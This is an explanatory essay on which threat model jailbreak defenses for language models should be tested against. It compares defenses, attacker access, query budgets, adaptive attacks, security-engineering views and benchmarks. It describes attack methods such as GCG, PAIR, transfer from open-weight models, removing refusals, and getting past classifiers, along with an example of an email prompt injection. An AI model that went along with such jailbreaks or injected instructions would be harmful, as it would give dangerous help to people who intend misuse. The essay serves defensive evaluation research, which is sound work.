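# What threat model a language model jailbreak defense should be tested against

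## Jailbreaks, the defenses against them, and what a threat model is

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are programs that produce text in reply to text. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, such as help with making a biological weapon or breaking into a company's network. A jailbreak is a way of prompting the model that makes it help anyway. Companies and academics have built many defenses against jailbreaks, and the only way to find out whether a defense works is to attack it. The result depends heavily on what the attacker wants, knows and can access, and on how long they keep trying. Security researchers call a description of these things a threat model, and they disagree about which one a jailbreak defense should be tested against.

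*SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of jailbreak attacks and defenses, defines a jailbreak formally. An attacker starts with a harmful request P that the model M normally refuses, applies a transformation T, such as a rewording, and sends T(P) instead. The model returns a response R = M(T(P)). The attack succeeds if a judge, who may be a person or another model, decides that R fulfills P, the original request, rather than T(P). A response that answers T(P) without providing the harmful content requested in P therefore counts as a failed attack.

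### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

People often confuse jailbreaks with another kind of attack, prompt injection. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) complained about this on his blog. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two by who attacks whom. In a jailbreak, the user works against the intent of the model's designer, while in a prompt injection, an outsider works against a user who has done nothing wrong. For example, a user might ask an AI assistant to summarize her email, and one of the messages might contain hidden instructions to send her files to a stranger.

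This attack can work on the assistant because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, compares the flaw to the one behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack on databases.

Jailbreaks and prompt injections overlap. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of prompt injection, point out that a jailbreak is defined by its goal and target, and an injection by how it works. Suppose a customer talks a shop's support bot into recommending a competitor. The attack is an injection because it overrides the shop's instructions, but the customer has obtained nothing that the model's safety training forbids. A user can also jailbreak a model that has no operator instructions to override.

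For testing, the attacker's position matters more than what the attack is called. A jailbreaker types directly to the model, reads the reply and tries again, while an outsider who plants text in a web page may never learn what the model did with it. The harm differs too. *Beware EviLLM* (2026) notes that with jailbreaks it is often unclear who the victim is. If there is one, it is usually somebody outside the conversation, and the harm depends on what the user does with the answer.

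### Where a defense can sit

Large developers put safeguards in several places at once. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model the company released in September 2026, describes one example.

Developers can defend a model as early as training, by rewarding it for refusing harmful requests. Many also generate attacks with a second model and train against those. Xu and colleagues find that this kind of defense is among the most common in the literature. It adds little overhead once the model is running, but developers have to repeat the work for each new model.

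The system prompt is the set of instructions that a chatbot's operator places before the conversation. The operator can add a safety warning there in minutes, but the warning is only more text for the same model that the attacker is trying to manipulate.

Filters are separate programs, often smaller language models, that check what goes into the main model or what comes out. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, began with one filter for inputs and one for outputs. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers got past this pair, partly with answers that seemed harmless when checked without the question. The replacement checks the question and answer together while the model is still writing the answer.

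Filters also raise computing costs and annoy users. Anthropic's earlier system added 23% to the computation and refused 0.38% of real traffic. At a million conversations a day, that would be 3,800 refusals, many of them presumably of harmless questions. The newer design runs a lightweight check on every exchange and sends only suspicious ones to a check that uses more computation, which reduced the share of flagged traffic to 0.05%. Claims of robustness should include figures for computation and refusals, because a chatbot could block every jailbreak by refusing every request.

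A defender can also monitor the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes to produce each word. A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the exchange is harmful. The probe adds little computation because the model already computes the activations. OpenAI uses classifiers of this general kind to trigger a separate check. When the activations look suspicious, the system stops sending text to the user until that check determines whether to block the answer or let it continue.

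Finally, a defense can act on the user's account. OpenAI sends accounts flagged by its monitors to automated and sometimes human review. It may then move the account to a stricter setting, suspend it or ban it. It also gives vetted biologists and security researchers help that the ordinary product withholds. Account enforcement can detect patterns over weeks that aren't visible in any single prompt, but it works best on people who would mind losing the account.

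Some attackers don't face all of these layers. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) are public, can run it without filters, monitors or an account, and can retrain it to remove the refusals. Some tests don't cover all of the layers either. OpenAI ran the main jailbreak evaluations in its system card on the model alone, and says that the safeguards it adds in production make harmful help much harder to get. A robustness figure for the model alone therefore doesn't measure the robustness of the product.

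### The parts of a threat model

The standard advice on threat models in machine learning comes from work on an older problem, in which tiny changes to a picture make an image classifier mislabel it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defense itself. Without one, the claim that a defense works is either trivially false, because the attacker may do anything, including rewriting the model's weights, or impossible to refute, because the defender can dismiss each successful attack afterwards as unrealistic.

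Carlini and colleagues divide a threat model into the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. For jailbreaks it helps to split capabilities further, into access, resources and constraints. Here are the five parts for an invented hobbyist with a free chatbot account:

| Part | Question | The hobbyist |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | What counts as winning? | One answer that the chatbot should have refused, on any topic, to show to friends |
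| Knowledge | What does the attacker know about the model and its defenses? | Tricks that other people have posted online, plus whatever the replies give away |
| Access | What can the attacker touch and see? | A text box, and the text that comes back |
| Resources | How much time, money, skill and computing power? | A free evening, no money, no programming, 40 messages a day |
| Constraints | What can't or won't the attacker do? | Won't open accounts under false names, and would hate to lose this one |

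Changing one row can change which defenses matter. The threat of a ban does little to deter a hobbyist who has many spare accounts. The goal matters just as much, because the hobbyist succeeds with a single forbidden answer, even a wrong one, whereas somebody building a weapon needs correct answers to a long series of connected questions. OpenAI is less worried about one response getting past one layer because it hypothesizes that a serious attacker would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting. This difference in goals is also why developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which are single techniques that work on most harmful requests in a domain (each study sets its own threshold for "most").

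Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a long-standing rule in security engineering, the defender assumes that the attacker knows how the defense works. The hobbyist doesn't know this, but other kinds of attacker are possible. OpenAI considers lone individuals, non-state groups, state programs, insiders and autonomous AI agents in its biological and chemical threat modeling, and the same entry in a row of the table is unlikely to fit all of them.

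Academic threat models also contain choices of this sort. Xu and colleagues, for instance, assume an attacker who cannot retrain the model or write the opening words of its answer. Such limits are legitimate as long as the paper states them. Carlini and colleagues hold that an attack outside the stated threat model may show that a defense is of little practical use, but does not break it, because the defense was not claimed to stop such attacks.

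### How researchers measure an attack

Access comes in three main grades, in the scheme that Nasr and colleagues use:

- **White-box access:** the attacker can read the model's weights and internal states and compute gradients, which show how a small change to the input would shift the output.
- **Black-box access with output probabilities:** the attacker can only send inputs, but gets back the probability that the model gave to each possible next word as well as the text.
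- **Black-box access with text only:** the attacker sees the reply and nothing else. This is the hobbyist's position.

Seeing the model's output probabilities helps an attacker a lot. If a refusal was 99% likely after one prompt and 90% likely after another, the attacker knows to build on the second, whereas the text alone would show only two refusals. Intermediate levels of access are also possible. For example, OpenAI gave outside testers what it calls grey-box access, which included feedback on which stage of the safeguards had blocked them.

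In principle, a defense that survives white-box attackers will also survive black-box ones, but the reverse does not follow. A white-box test supports this inference only if the attack was a good one. Nasr and colleagues describe gradient-based attacks on language models as still unreliable, and say that expert humans, working by trial and error, routinely do better than automated methods. A test can therefore be weak even when the attacker has complete access to the model.

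A query budget is the number of calls to the target system that the attacker may make. GCG, an automated attack from 2023, takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to tune a string of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). At 40 messages a day, the hobbyist would need about 17 and a half years, and the attack also requires gradients. But a small budget protects less than it seems to when attackers share their work, because somebody else can run the search on an open-weight model and post the result. Vassilev and colleagues warn that strings found this way can carry over to closed models, in which case the hobbyist needs only one message.

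A static test uses a fixed set of attack prompts, while an adaptive attacker changes the attack to suit the defense. OpenAI's system card reports both kinds of test. For the static test, the company assembled prompts that attacker models had produced to break earlier GPT models, and it says the earlier models' lower scores are therefore to be expected. In the adaptive test, the attackers read the model's answers and adjust over several turns. If they have a budget of *n* attempts, the model passes only if it withstands all *n*. Carlini and colleagues considered tests without an adaptive attacker to be "of very limited utility."

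Judging whether a jailbreak succeeded requires a threshold for harmful answers. In the tests by Cunningham and colleagues, language models grade each answer against a list of criteria, and an answer counts as harmful if it meets at least half as many of them as an answer from an unprotected model. Raising that threshold to nine tenths would make the same defense look stronger.

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a response judged harmful. The figure changes if testers count attempts instead of requests. If an attacker makes ten attempts at each of 100 requests and succeeds exactly once on 50 of them, the success rate is 50% by request and 5% by attempt. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) therefore recommends that testers who want comparable rates specify the threat model, define exactly what quantity they are estimating, and check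 that complying with the requests would actually meet the criteria for success.

### One defense, two scores

In a hypothetical test, two attackers, Nora and Felix, take turns attacking a chatbot behind a filter. The test uses a list of 200 harmful requests and a strict judge, and both attackers have text-only access.

Nora copies a jailbreak from a website and tries it once on each of 200 requests. The filter's developers have seen this jailbreak before. She gets two harmful answers, a success rate of 1%.

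Felix has read the developers' description of the filter. He has also written a program that rewords a request whenever the chatbot refuses, up to 500 times. Suppose he is no more skillful than Nora, and each try has the same 1% chance of working. If the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* tries works is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the chance per try. With *p* = 0.01 and *n* = 500, that is 99.3%, so Felix should get harmful answers to about 199 of the 200 requests.

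Real attempts are not independent in this way. Some requests may never succeed however often Felix tries, which would hold his score down. But his knowledge of the filter should help him. If it raises his chance to 5% per try, he reaches 99% after 90 tries instead of about 460. Gaps this large also occur in real tests. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defenses, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero, and achieved rates above 90% against most of them.

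The filter, requests and judge were the same for Nora and Felix. The developers can truthfully say that their filter stopped 99% of jailbreak attempts, even though a patient person with a script can get answers to nearly all the requests. Which of these results should we use to judge the filter?

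## What security engineering says about choosing an adversary

Long before chatbots existed, security engineers were arguing about which attacker to plan for. Some assume the strongest attacker possible, and would judge the filter by Felix's result. Others plan for the attackers they are likely to face, and would first ask how many people like Felix there are, what they want and what resources they have.

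### Assuming the strongest attacker

The oldest form of the worst-case view comes from military telegraphy. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), Auguste Kerckhoffs proposed six principles for army ciphers. One, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, is that messages should stay safe as long as the key stays secret, even if the enemy knows the method. The army doesn't have to publish its method, but a method that thousands of people use will probably leak, and replacing it takes far longer than changing a key.

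A jailbreak filter usually has no equivalent of a cryptographic key. Its weights come closest, but a developer can't replace them quickly. So when researchers apply Kerckhoffs's principle to filters, they assume the attacker knows the design, but the defender lacks the small, replaceable secret that keeps a cryptographic system secure under the same assumption.

In the early 1980s the computer scientists Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao described an attacker for testing protocols, which are fixed exchanges of messages such as the one a browser and a bank use to agree on a key. The Dolev-Yao attacker controls the whole network and can read, block, alter, replay or invent any message, but can't decrypt anything without the right key. An analyst checks whether any sequence of these actions would reveal a secret the protocol is meant to protect. If none would, the secret is safe even from someone who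 controls the network, such as the operator of a café's wifi.

Cryptographers also define security against every attacker within a computational limit. As Nasr and colleagues note, the usual limit is polynomial time, meaning the attacker's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the key length *n*, such as *n*³. A scheme is secure if every such attacker's advantage over blind guessing shrinks faster than 1/*n*ᶜ for every constant *c*. Trying every key takes 2ⁿ steps, which exceeds the limit. For a 128-bit key, this would take about 10 billion billion years at a trillion guesses a second.

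The definition covers every method that fits within the limit, so nobody has to predict how the attacker will think. The proofs usually assume that some mathematical problem is hard, but the assumption is written down, so other people can challenge it. Even these attackers are limited, since the Dolev-Yao attacker lacks the keys and the polynomial-time attacker lacks the computing power, but both limits are precise enough to use in proofs.

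### Asking who will attack, and what it costs them

Schneier (1999) argues in *Attack Trees* that the word "security" means little without answers to the questions "Secure from whom?" and "Secure for how long?" A traditional way to answer them is to calculate the work factor, the effort needed to break a system, and compare it with the attacker's resources.

A password of four lowercase letters has 26⁴ = 456,976 possibilities. A person typing ten guesses a minute, nonstop, would need about a month to try them all, while a computer making a million guesses a second would finish in under half a second. Whether the password is adequate depends on which of these attackers the defender expects.

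The calculation is easy because the attacker has to search a list of known length. Most protections instead fail when someone finds a mistake, and it is hard to estimate how long that will take. Jailbreaks mostly depend on finding such mistakes. Fred Schneider (2007), in *Introduction*, the first chapter of a draft textbook, points out that an attack may take a lot of effort to design but little to launch, because its inventor can package it for anyone to use.

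Schneider wants engineers to decide on the threats before they design defenses, since otherwise they may defend against the wrong adversary. He ranks threats from people who blunder into trouble, through hackers, criminals and terrorists, up to nation-states, and tells engineers to concentrate on weaknesses that the threats they have identified could exploit. He adds that ignoring the other weaknesses is risky, because an attack that nobody can carry out now may become possible later.

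An analyst can organize this reasoning with Schneier's attack trees, which put the attacker's goal at the top and the ways of reaching it below. The analyst adds up the costs of the steps in each route, then picks the cheapest route.

In a small attack tree with invented costs, an attacker wants a correct answer to one dangerous question and can get it in three ways. A chatbot's developers then improve their filter, raising the cost of beating it from $900 to $9,000.

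| Route | Steps, all of them necessary | Cost before | Cost after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak the chatbot | Beat the filter ($900, later $9,000), overcome the model's refusals ($300), check the answer ($200) | $1,400 | $9,500 |
| Use an open-weight model | Rent a computer ($150), remove the refusals ($250), check the answer ($200) | $600 | $600 |
| Bribe an expert | One payment ($5,000) | $5,000 | $5,000 |
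| Cheapest route | | $600 | $600 |

The filter is now ten times as hard to beat, but the attacker still pays the same amount. Now suppose the open-weight model isn't good enough to answer the question, which removes that route. The improvement still adds $8,100 to the cost of a jailbreak, but the attacker pays only $3,600 more, up from $1,400 to $5,000, because bribing the expert is now the cheapest route.

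Schneier has a similar example with a safe. The cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to somebody who knows the combination. If the owner pays this person enough to raise the bribe to $80,000, the cost of opening the safe rises only to $60,000, because an attacker can hire thugs to threaten the person instead. Which attacks matter also depends on the attacker. Schneier notes that organized criminals may accept the risk of prison, but bored graduate students who study a system usually won't bribe or blackmail anyone.

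The result also depends on the choice of goal. If the chatbot's developers only want to know how hard it is to get the answer *from their chatbot*, the tree has a single route and all of the improvement counts. A company might reasonably care about this narrower goal, for legal reasons or because it expects its model to be much better than the alternatives, but a figure for it doesn't measure how much safer the public is.

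Adam Shostack, who worked on threat modeling at Microsoft, would start from the software's design rather than the attacker, because engineers know their own design. In *Think Like An Attacker* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2008), he complained that the advice to think like an attacker may help a few experts but gives everyone else no steps to follow. In his *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (2024), a team asks what it is working on, what could go wrong, how it will respond and whether it did the job well.

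He words the third question to allow answers other than a fix. A team can also remove the feature, transfer the risk to someone else, or accept the risk. A chatbot company might accept that people will trick its model into swearing, and instead spend the money on preventing it from helping with biological weapons. An attack success rate averaged over both kinds of request would hide this decision.

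### Why most possible attacks never happen

Most people ignore most security advice and come to no harm. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) offers an explanation. Attackers don't always find the weakest link, or nearly everybody would be a victim. An attacker who targets people in bulk needs to make a profit on average. A dog's name may occasionally open a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

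Herley argues in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that the traditional picture of an attack can't describe two billion internet users. In that picture, a single attacker, Mallory, tries every possible attack on a single user, Alice, until something works, so Alice has to block them all. On the internet, there would be a thousand users for each criminal even if there were two million criminals.

For a criminal who wants money, the average gain across all attacks, including failed ones, has to exceed the average cost. Finding the right victims is a large part of that cost. Suppose a fraction *d* of people would be profitable to attack, and the criminal needs a fraction *T* of attacks to pay off. When *d* is small, the criminal must find a visible sign that is at least *T*/*d* times as common among profitable targets as among everyone else. If one person in 10,000 is profitable and one attack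 in 20 has to succeed, the sign must be at least 500 times as common. For comparison, Herley cites mammogram figures in which a positive result is only about 14.5 times as common among women with cancer as among women without it.

The part about finding victims mostly doesn't apply to jailbreaks, because a person who wants a forbidden answer already knows where the chatbot is. A published jailbreak is also what Herley calls a scalable attack, one whose total cost barely rises as the number of targets grows, except that with a jailbreak the number of attackers grows instead. Herley thinks everyone has to defend against scalable attacks, and looks for attacks to neglect among the ones that don't scale.

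His point about turning access into money applies better to jailbreaks. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so a stolen password is worth little without accomplices to move the money out of reach. An answer from a jailbroken model may similarly be of little use to someone who lacks the skill, materials or patience to act on it.

Herley limits his conclusions to crime for profit. This limit matters a great deal for the gravest misuse, because the profit condition compares the attacker's gain with the attacker's cost and leaves out the victims' losses. A terrorist attack may be very unprofitable and still kill many people. The defender's ability to recover also matters. A bank can wait to see which frauds become common before responding, because it survives each of them, but waiting is a poor plan when a single attack would be catastrophic.

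### The same dispute in machine learning

Researchers who study attacks on image classifiers argued in 2018 about which attackers to defend against. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) surveyed papers about defenses against tiny changes to a picture. In well over fifty of them, the rules were roughly that the attacker receives a random picture and may change it only slightly, by some mathematical measure of distance. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would have to obey these rules and couldn't find a compelling one.

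The most common example in these papers was a stop sign subtly altered to make a self-driving car misread it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker could knock the sign over instead, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Signs already get knocked over.

Real attackers may know less mathematics than researchers, but they can be stronger than the attackers in papers because they don't have to follow the same rules. Gilmer and colleagues tested the best defense of the time for pictures of handwritten digits, which had survived many attacks within the usual limits on changing the image. When they changed the background as much as they liked while leaving the digit readable, the defense failed every time. In another test, they drew a line across the picture at a random angle, and the median number of tries before the classifier made a mistake was six.

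Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, adds a dissenting section about how to weigh ordinary errors against errors under attack. He considers it too optimistic to assume that an attacker is never present and too pessimistic to assume that one always is. If attackers supply a fraction *a* of the inputs, and the model's error rate is *e*₀ on ordinary inputs and *e*₁ on attacks, the overall error rate is (1 − *a*)*e*₀ + *a**e*₁. In one of the paper's comparisons, a defended model beat an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

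For a chatbot, *e*₀ would include refusals of harmless requests. The formula would also need weights, since one answer that helps somebody build a weapon is much worse than one refusal of a harmless request. With these weights, a defense can be worthwhile even if attackers are very rare.

Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues continued the argument in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023). They use industry case studies to argue that people who attack deployed machine learning systems mostly rely on simple tactics, and they want threat models to be precise and to account for costs. Jailbreak research addresses a more realistic threat than research on subtly altered stop signs, because people do jailbreak chatbots. But as with the stop signs, a motivated attacker will probably skip any particular attack if there is an easier way to get the same result.

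### Why "harmful" is harder to test than "wrong"

A worst-case claim has the form "no attacker of this kind can win." Testing it requires a definition of winning. This is simple for an image classifier. If the picture shows a cat, the attacker wins when the program fails to label it as one. The limits on the attacker can be just as exact, for instance that no pixel may change by more than 8/255 of its range.

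Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, argue that language models have made it hard to define an attack clearly. Whether text is harmful is a matter of judgment and depends on context. The attacker may send any text, so the set of attacks has no natural boundary. Even the rule that any input leading to harmful text counts as an attack is flawed, because someone could satisfy it by pasting in a harmful passage and asking the model to repeat it, which would reveal no meaningful new weakness.

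The judge introduces its own errors. Rando and colleagues note that many automated judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, even if it is harmless. An attack that works on the chatbot may also work on the judge, which then records a real success as a failure. If a developer uses the same model as both the filter and the judge, the filter blocks every answer the judge would call harmful, so the defense gets a perfect score no matter what it lets through. Human judges don't fully solve these problems, because non-experts also struggle to tell whether instructions for a bomb would work.

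Rando and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers see jailbreaks as the simpler problem, because an image classifier must label every kind of picture correctly, while a chatbot only has to avoid certain behavior, whatever the context. This seems right for a few narrow cases, such as never printing a particular secret string. It is less convincing for chemistry or computer security, where the same paragraph may help a student and a criminal.

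They suggest that researchers say whether a paper is meant to expose a real danger or to advance scientific understanding. Showing a clearly harmful result can be enough to expose a danger, even without an exact definition of harm. For scientific understanding, they prefer narrow, formally defined problems on which people can measure progress. A study of this second kind might define success as making the model output one exact phrase. Its result would be reproducible, but a developer couldn't present it as evidence that criminals will fail to jailbreak the model.

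### Whether to limit the attacker's computation

Nasr and colleagues give their attackers a large amount of computing power, whatever their level of access, because they say they want to find out whether a defense is effective, not how hard it is to break. If a test stops the attack early, a good score may reflect the tester's limited computing power instead of the strength of the defense. They accept that a defense can rely on the amount of computation needed to break it, as encryption does, but only if that amount is beyond current technology. They don't accept a defense that a cluster of graphics processors can break in 24 hours.

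This is a good argument against calling such a defense secure, but a weaker one for ignoring the cost of breaking it. Herley objects that under the traditional threat model a defender must block everything, so blocking almost everything is worth no more than blocking nothing, and there is no basis for choosing between imperfect defenses. A test that only records whether some attack eventually worked gives the same grade to a defense that costs $5 to break and one that costs $50,000. A chatbot company needs to know the difference, because nearly every defense it can buy today is imperfect.

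If the 24-hour cluster has 64 processors at an invented price of $3 an hour each, the attack costs 64 × 3 × 24 = $4,608. That would deter most hobbyists but not a government. If the attack produces a universal jailbreak that a thousand people use, the cost falls to about $4.61 per person, which is hardly a barrier. If the attacker instead has to repeat the search for each of a hundred questions, the total cost is $460,800.

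So the economic case against unrestricted computation is strong when every new request takes the attacker about as much work as the last one, but weak when one person can do the work once and share the result. Herley mentions a defense in ordinary software that places a program's parts at random locations in memory, so that an attacker has to redo the attack for each machine instead of using one that works on all of them. A jailbreak defense with the same effect would still fail a test that allows unrestricted computation, but it could be well worth having.

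### What each result entitles a defender to claim

A good score on a static test shows that a defense stops the prompts in the test. If the developers have evidence that much of their traffic comes from people who copy those prompts from websites, they can also claim that the defense stops those people. The score doesn't show that the defense stops anyone who changes the prompts.

A successful unrestricted attack refutes any claim that the defense is robust within the stated threat model, and one success is enough to refute a claim that nobody can bypass it. The success doesn't show that real attackers will do the same, or that the defense is useless against people with less time and money.

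A failed attack is much harder to interpret. Suppose testers make 3,000 independent attempts and all fail. A standard statistical rule lets them be 95% confident that the chance of success per attempt is below about 3/3,000, or 0.1%. But at 0.1%, an attacker who makes 5,000 such attempts still has a 99.3% chance of succeeding at least once. The rule also assumes that the attacker's attempts resemble the testers', and a cleverer attacker's won't. Cryptographers can sometimes avoid this problem by proving that any successful attack would also solve a famous hard problem. Rando and colleagues see little hope of building jailbreak defenses on principled foundations of this kind, because neither the attacker's goal nor the set of possible attacks has a formal definition.

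Gilmer and colleagues suggest checking such results for what they call hardness inversion. A stronger attacker can always copy a weaker one, so a defense should never score better against the stronger attacker. If a filter appears to hold up better against attackers who can read its weights than against those who can't, the testers haven't tried hard enough.

A test with a limited budget supports a claim such as "an attacker with $500, text-only access and no expert help failed on 95 of 100 requests." A developer can compare this claim with what it knows about its likely attackers, which it can't do if the test shows only that the defense broke. But the claim's usefulness depends on how strong the evidence is that real attackers have about $500, and the claim goes out of date when computing gets cheaper or somebody publishes a better attack.

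## Which attackers papers and benchmarks assume

Papers about jailbreak defenses usually describe an attacker near the beginning, but the attacker in their experiments is often weaker than the one described, and occasionally stronger.

### The attacker in the description

Four of the works compared here propose defenses. *SELFDEFEND* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) runs a second language model beside the chatbot to look for harmful requests. *AISA* (Song, Xie and Yin, 2026) reads a warning signal from the chatbot's activations and uses it to steer the answer toward a refusal. *DOUBTPROBE* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has a model break each request into parts and rebuild it from those parts alone. If something important goes missing, the system treats this as a sign of concealment and blocks the request. *AlcaTRAz* (Reš, Kaška and colleagues, 2026) adds punctuation to the user's request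 in an attempt to disrupt a jailbreak's carefully chosen wording without changing the meaning of an honest question.

The other four mostly study attacks, or test defenses that somebody else invented. Xu and colleagues surveyed the field. Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, tried five kinds of attack on seven small open-weight models. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, audited six published defenses, and Hossain, Ahad and colleagues (2026) trained language models to write jailbreaks in bulk. Their attackers look like this:

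| Work | Access | Knows the defense? | Adapts? | Turns | Budget | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Black-box | Not stated | Yes, seeks the best possible prompt | Not stated | No limit stated | An answer that fulfills a preset harmful request |
| Song and colleagues | Black-box, plus white-box access to other models | No | Only on the other models, beforehand | Not stated | "Sufficient" computing power | Any unsafe or policy-violating answer |
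| Yin and colleagues | Black-box | Can't see its internals | Yes, seeks the best possible prompt | Not stated | No limit stated | A harmful answer that gets past the defense |
| Reš and colleagues | Prompts only | Three attackers: no, partly, fully | Only the fully informed one | Not stated | Not stated | An answer that fulfills the malicious request |
| Xu and colleagues | Black-box or white-box | Not stated | Yes | One or several | Not stated, but wants to save effort | Policy violations across many requests and models |
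| Niloy and Rahaman | Black-box | Can't see the system prompt | Yes, over many queries | Not stated | No limit stated | Any harmful or policy-violating answer |
| Pratap and colleagues | Black-box | No | No | One or four | Not stated | Content the model should refuse |
| Hossain and colleagues | Black-box | Not stated | Yes, offline | One | "Substantial" offline computing | Usable help with one of 14 kinds of cyberattack |

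None of the eight gives a figure for the attacker's budget, so a reader can't tell whether the attacker may try ten times or ten million. Yet the number of tries was the main difference between Nora's 1% and Felix's 99%.

Wang and colleagues and Yin and colleagues express the attacker's aim mathematically. In the simpler version, the attacker wants to reach

sup_P Pr[Judge(R, G) = true],

where G is the harmful goal, P is a prompt and R is the model's response to it. "Sup" here means the highest value that any prompt can reach, so the formula describes somebody who finds the best prompt in existence. A static test measures something else, namely the average over a list of prompts. If three prompts work 1%, 2% and 60% of the time, the average is 21%, but an attacker who has found the third prompt succeeds 60% of the time.

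The works also disagree about which attacker is typical. Song and colleagues say that attackers most commonly write a prompt by hand or copy one from an online forum. Hossain and colleagues say the main real-world risk is an attacker who refines a prompt offline, with a lot of computing power, and then sends a single message. Neither group supports its claim with data on real attackers. Testing against the first attacker requires an up-to-date collection of public prompts, while testing against the second requires someone with a cluster of processors.

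### The attacker in the experiments

Reš and colleagues describe three kinds of attacker. The first doesn't know that a defense exists, the second knows that something alters the prompts but not how, and the third knows the exact rule and can redesign the attack around it. They tested only the first, though they consider the second realistic, and they claim no robustness against the third. They say that papers on this kind of defense commonly leave out attackers who tailor the attack to it.

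They applied 22 jailbreak methods to 1,120 harmful requests, kept the unmodified requests as a 23rd condition, and sent the resulting 25,760 prompts to 33 open-weight models. A judge model scored each answer from 0 (no help) to 10 (full compliance). The defense cut the share of answers scoring 8 or more from 49.8% to 26.9%. A stronger attacker can always copy a weaker one, so the other two attackers could achieve at least roughly 26.9%, but the test does not measure how much more.

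The attacker in the DoubtProbe paper may send any text and can see whether the system answers. Yin and colleagues nevertheless used fixed prompts for most of their experiments, to make the comparison with other defenses fair. The average success rate across these fixed attack sets was 3.3%. Some of the prompts came from PAIR, an attack in which one language model repeatedly rewrites a prompt after reading the target's replies. Other researchers had produced these PAIR prompts earlier against other models, and they succeeded against DoubtProbe 4.9% of the time. When Yin and colleagues ran PAIR live against the defended system, it succeeded on 10 of 100 requests, and the strongest of their three live attacks succeeded on 22. The live PAIR runs used a different threshold for success, so the two PAIR figures are only roughly comparable.

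Niloy and Rahaman's threat model allows the attacker to "iterate across multiple queries", but they ran each prompt only once. The models' answers were partly random, so a second try with the same prompt could have gone differently. Their tests of defenses used only 20 prompts on each of two models. A safety reminder in the system prompt reduced the attack success rate from 50% to 10% on one model and from 45% to 5% on the other. These figures depend on a judge that looks for standard refusal phrases, and they found that it had counted at least 80 refusals as successful attacks because the refusals contained curly apostrophes instead of straight ones. On the main set of 250 prompts, the attack success rate for one of the models was 40.8% according to this judge and 18.4% according to a language model judge.

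The attacker that Song and colleagues describe has enough computing power to optimize prompts on other models. Their tests cover nine kinds of automated or published attack but leave out GCG and similar methods, which tune a string of gibberish. They give sensible reasons: these attacks take a lot of computing power, rarely work on a new model, and often fail if somebody rewords the prompt slightly. But those reasons, if good, also support describing a less capable attacker.

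*SELFDEFEND*, by contrast, reports tests against a stronger attacker than its threat model assumes. Wang and colleagues' threat model requires only black-box access, but they also ran GCG with full access to the defending model. The attack fooled the two versions of their model 8% and 9% of the time, and Llama Guard, a widely used safety filter from Meta, every time. The results are dated, since the protected chatbots are from 2024 or earlier, but they support a stronger claim than the threat model makes.

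The survey by Xu and colleagues lists 34 attacks published since 2023. Only six need white-box access to the target, and at most five rely on a conversation with several turns, but 24 use feedback from a model to improve the prompt. In a static test, researchers save the final prompts and send them to a different, defended model without using that model's feedback to improve them.

Xu and colleagues also compared 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys, and say that 20 of them measured attacks by success rate alone. They propose several further measures, two of which bear on the threat model. One is overhead, the number of tokens and the time an attack uses, which would fill the empty budget column. The other is the transfer ratio, η/α, where α is the success rate on the model the attacker practiced on and η is the rate when the same prompts go to another model. Suppose an attacker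 prepares offline on their own copy of an open-weight model, and the attack works on 60% of requests there but on 15% against a commercial chatbot. The ratio is 0.25, meaning the attack succeeds a quarter as often on the chatbot. The transfer ratio would be useful to know for the attackers that Song and colleagues and Hossain and colleagues describe.

### How researchers built the standard benchmarks

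Three collections of harmful requests recur in these experiments. The oldest is AdvBench, which Andy Zou and colleagues released in 2023 together with GCG. They had an uncensored language model write many harmful instructions, using a few handwritten ones as examples, and then cut them down by hand. The public version has 520 instructions. Most are a single blunt sentence, such as a request for a bomb tutorial or for malware that disables antivirus software, and many are near-duplicates. The requests aren't categorized, so Reš and colleagues used a language model to sort them.

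HarmBench, by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2024), has 510 requests and came with a comparison of 18 attack methods on 33 models and defenses. About 200 of the requests are plain text like AdvBench's. The rest ask for copyrighted text, refer to an accompanying image, or include background text that makes them more specific. Requests with background text are closer to what a person with a real project might ask, but many papers use only the plain ones, as Song and colleagues did.

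JailbreakBench, by Patrick Chao and colleagues (2024), is smaller. It has 100 harmful requests in ten categories and 100 harmless ones on similar topics, so that testers can notice when a defense refuses everything. Chao and colleagues wrote about half of the harmful requests themselves and took the others from earlier collections, including AdvBench. They also store the full jailbreak prompts that attacks produced against models such as Vicuna and Llama 2, both from 2023, so others can reuse them without rerunning the attacks.

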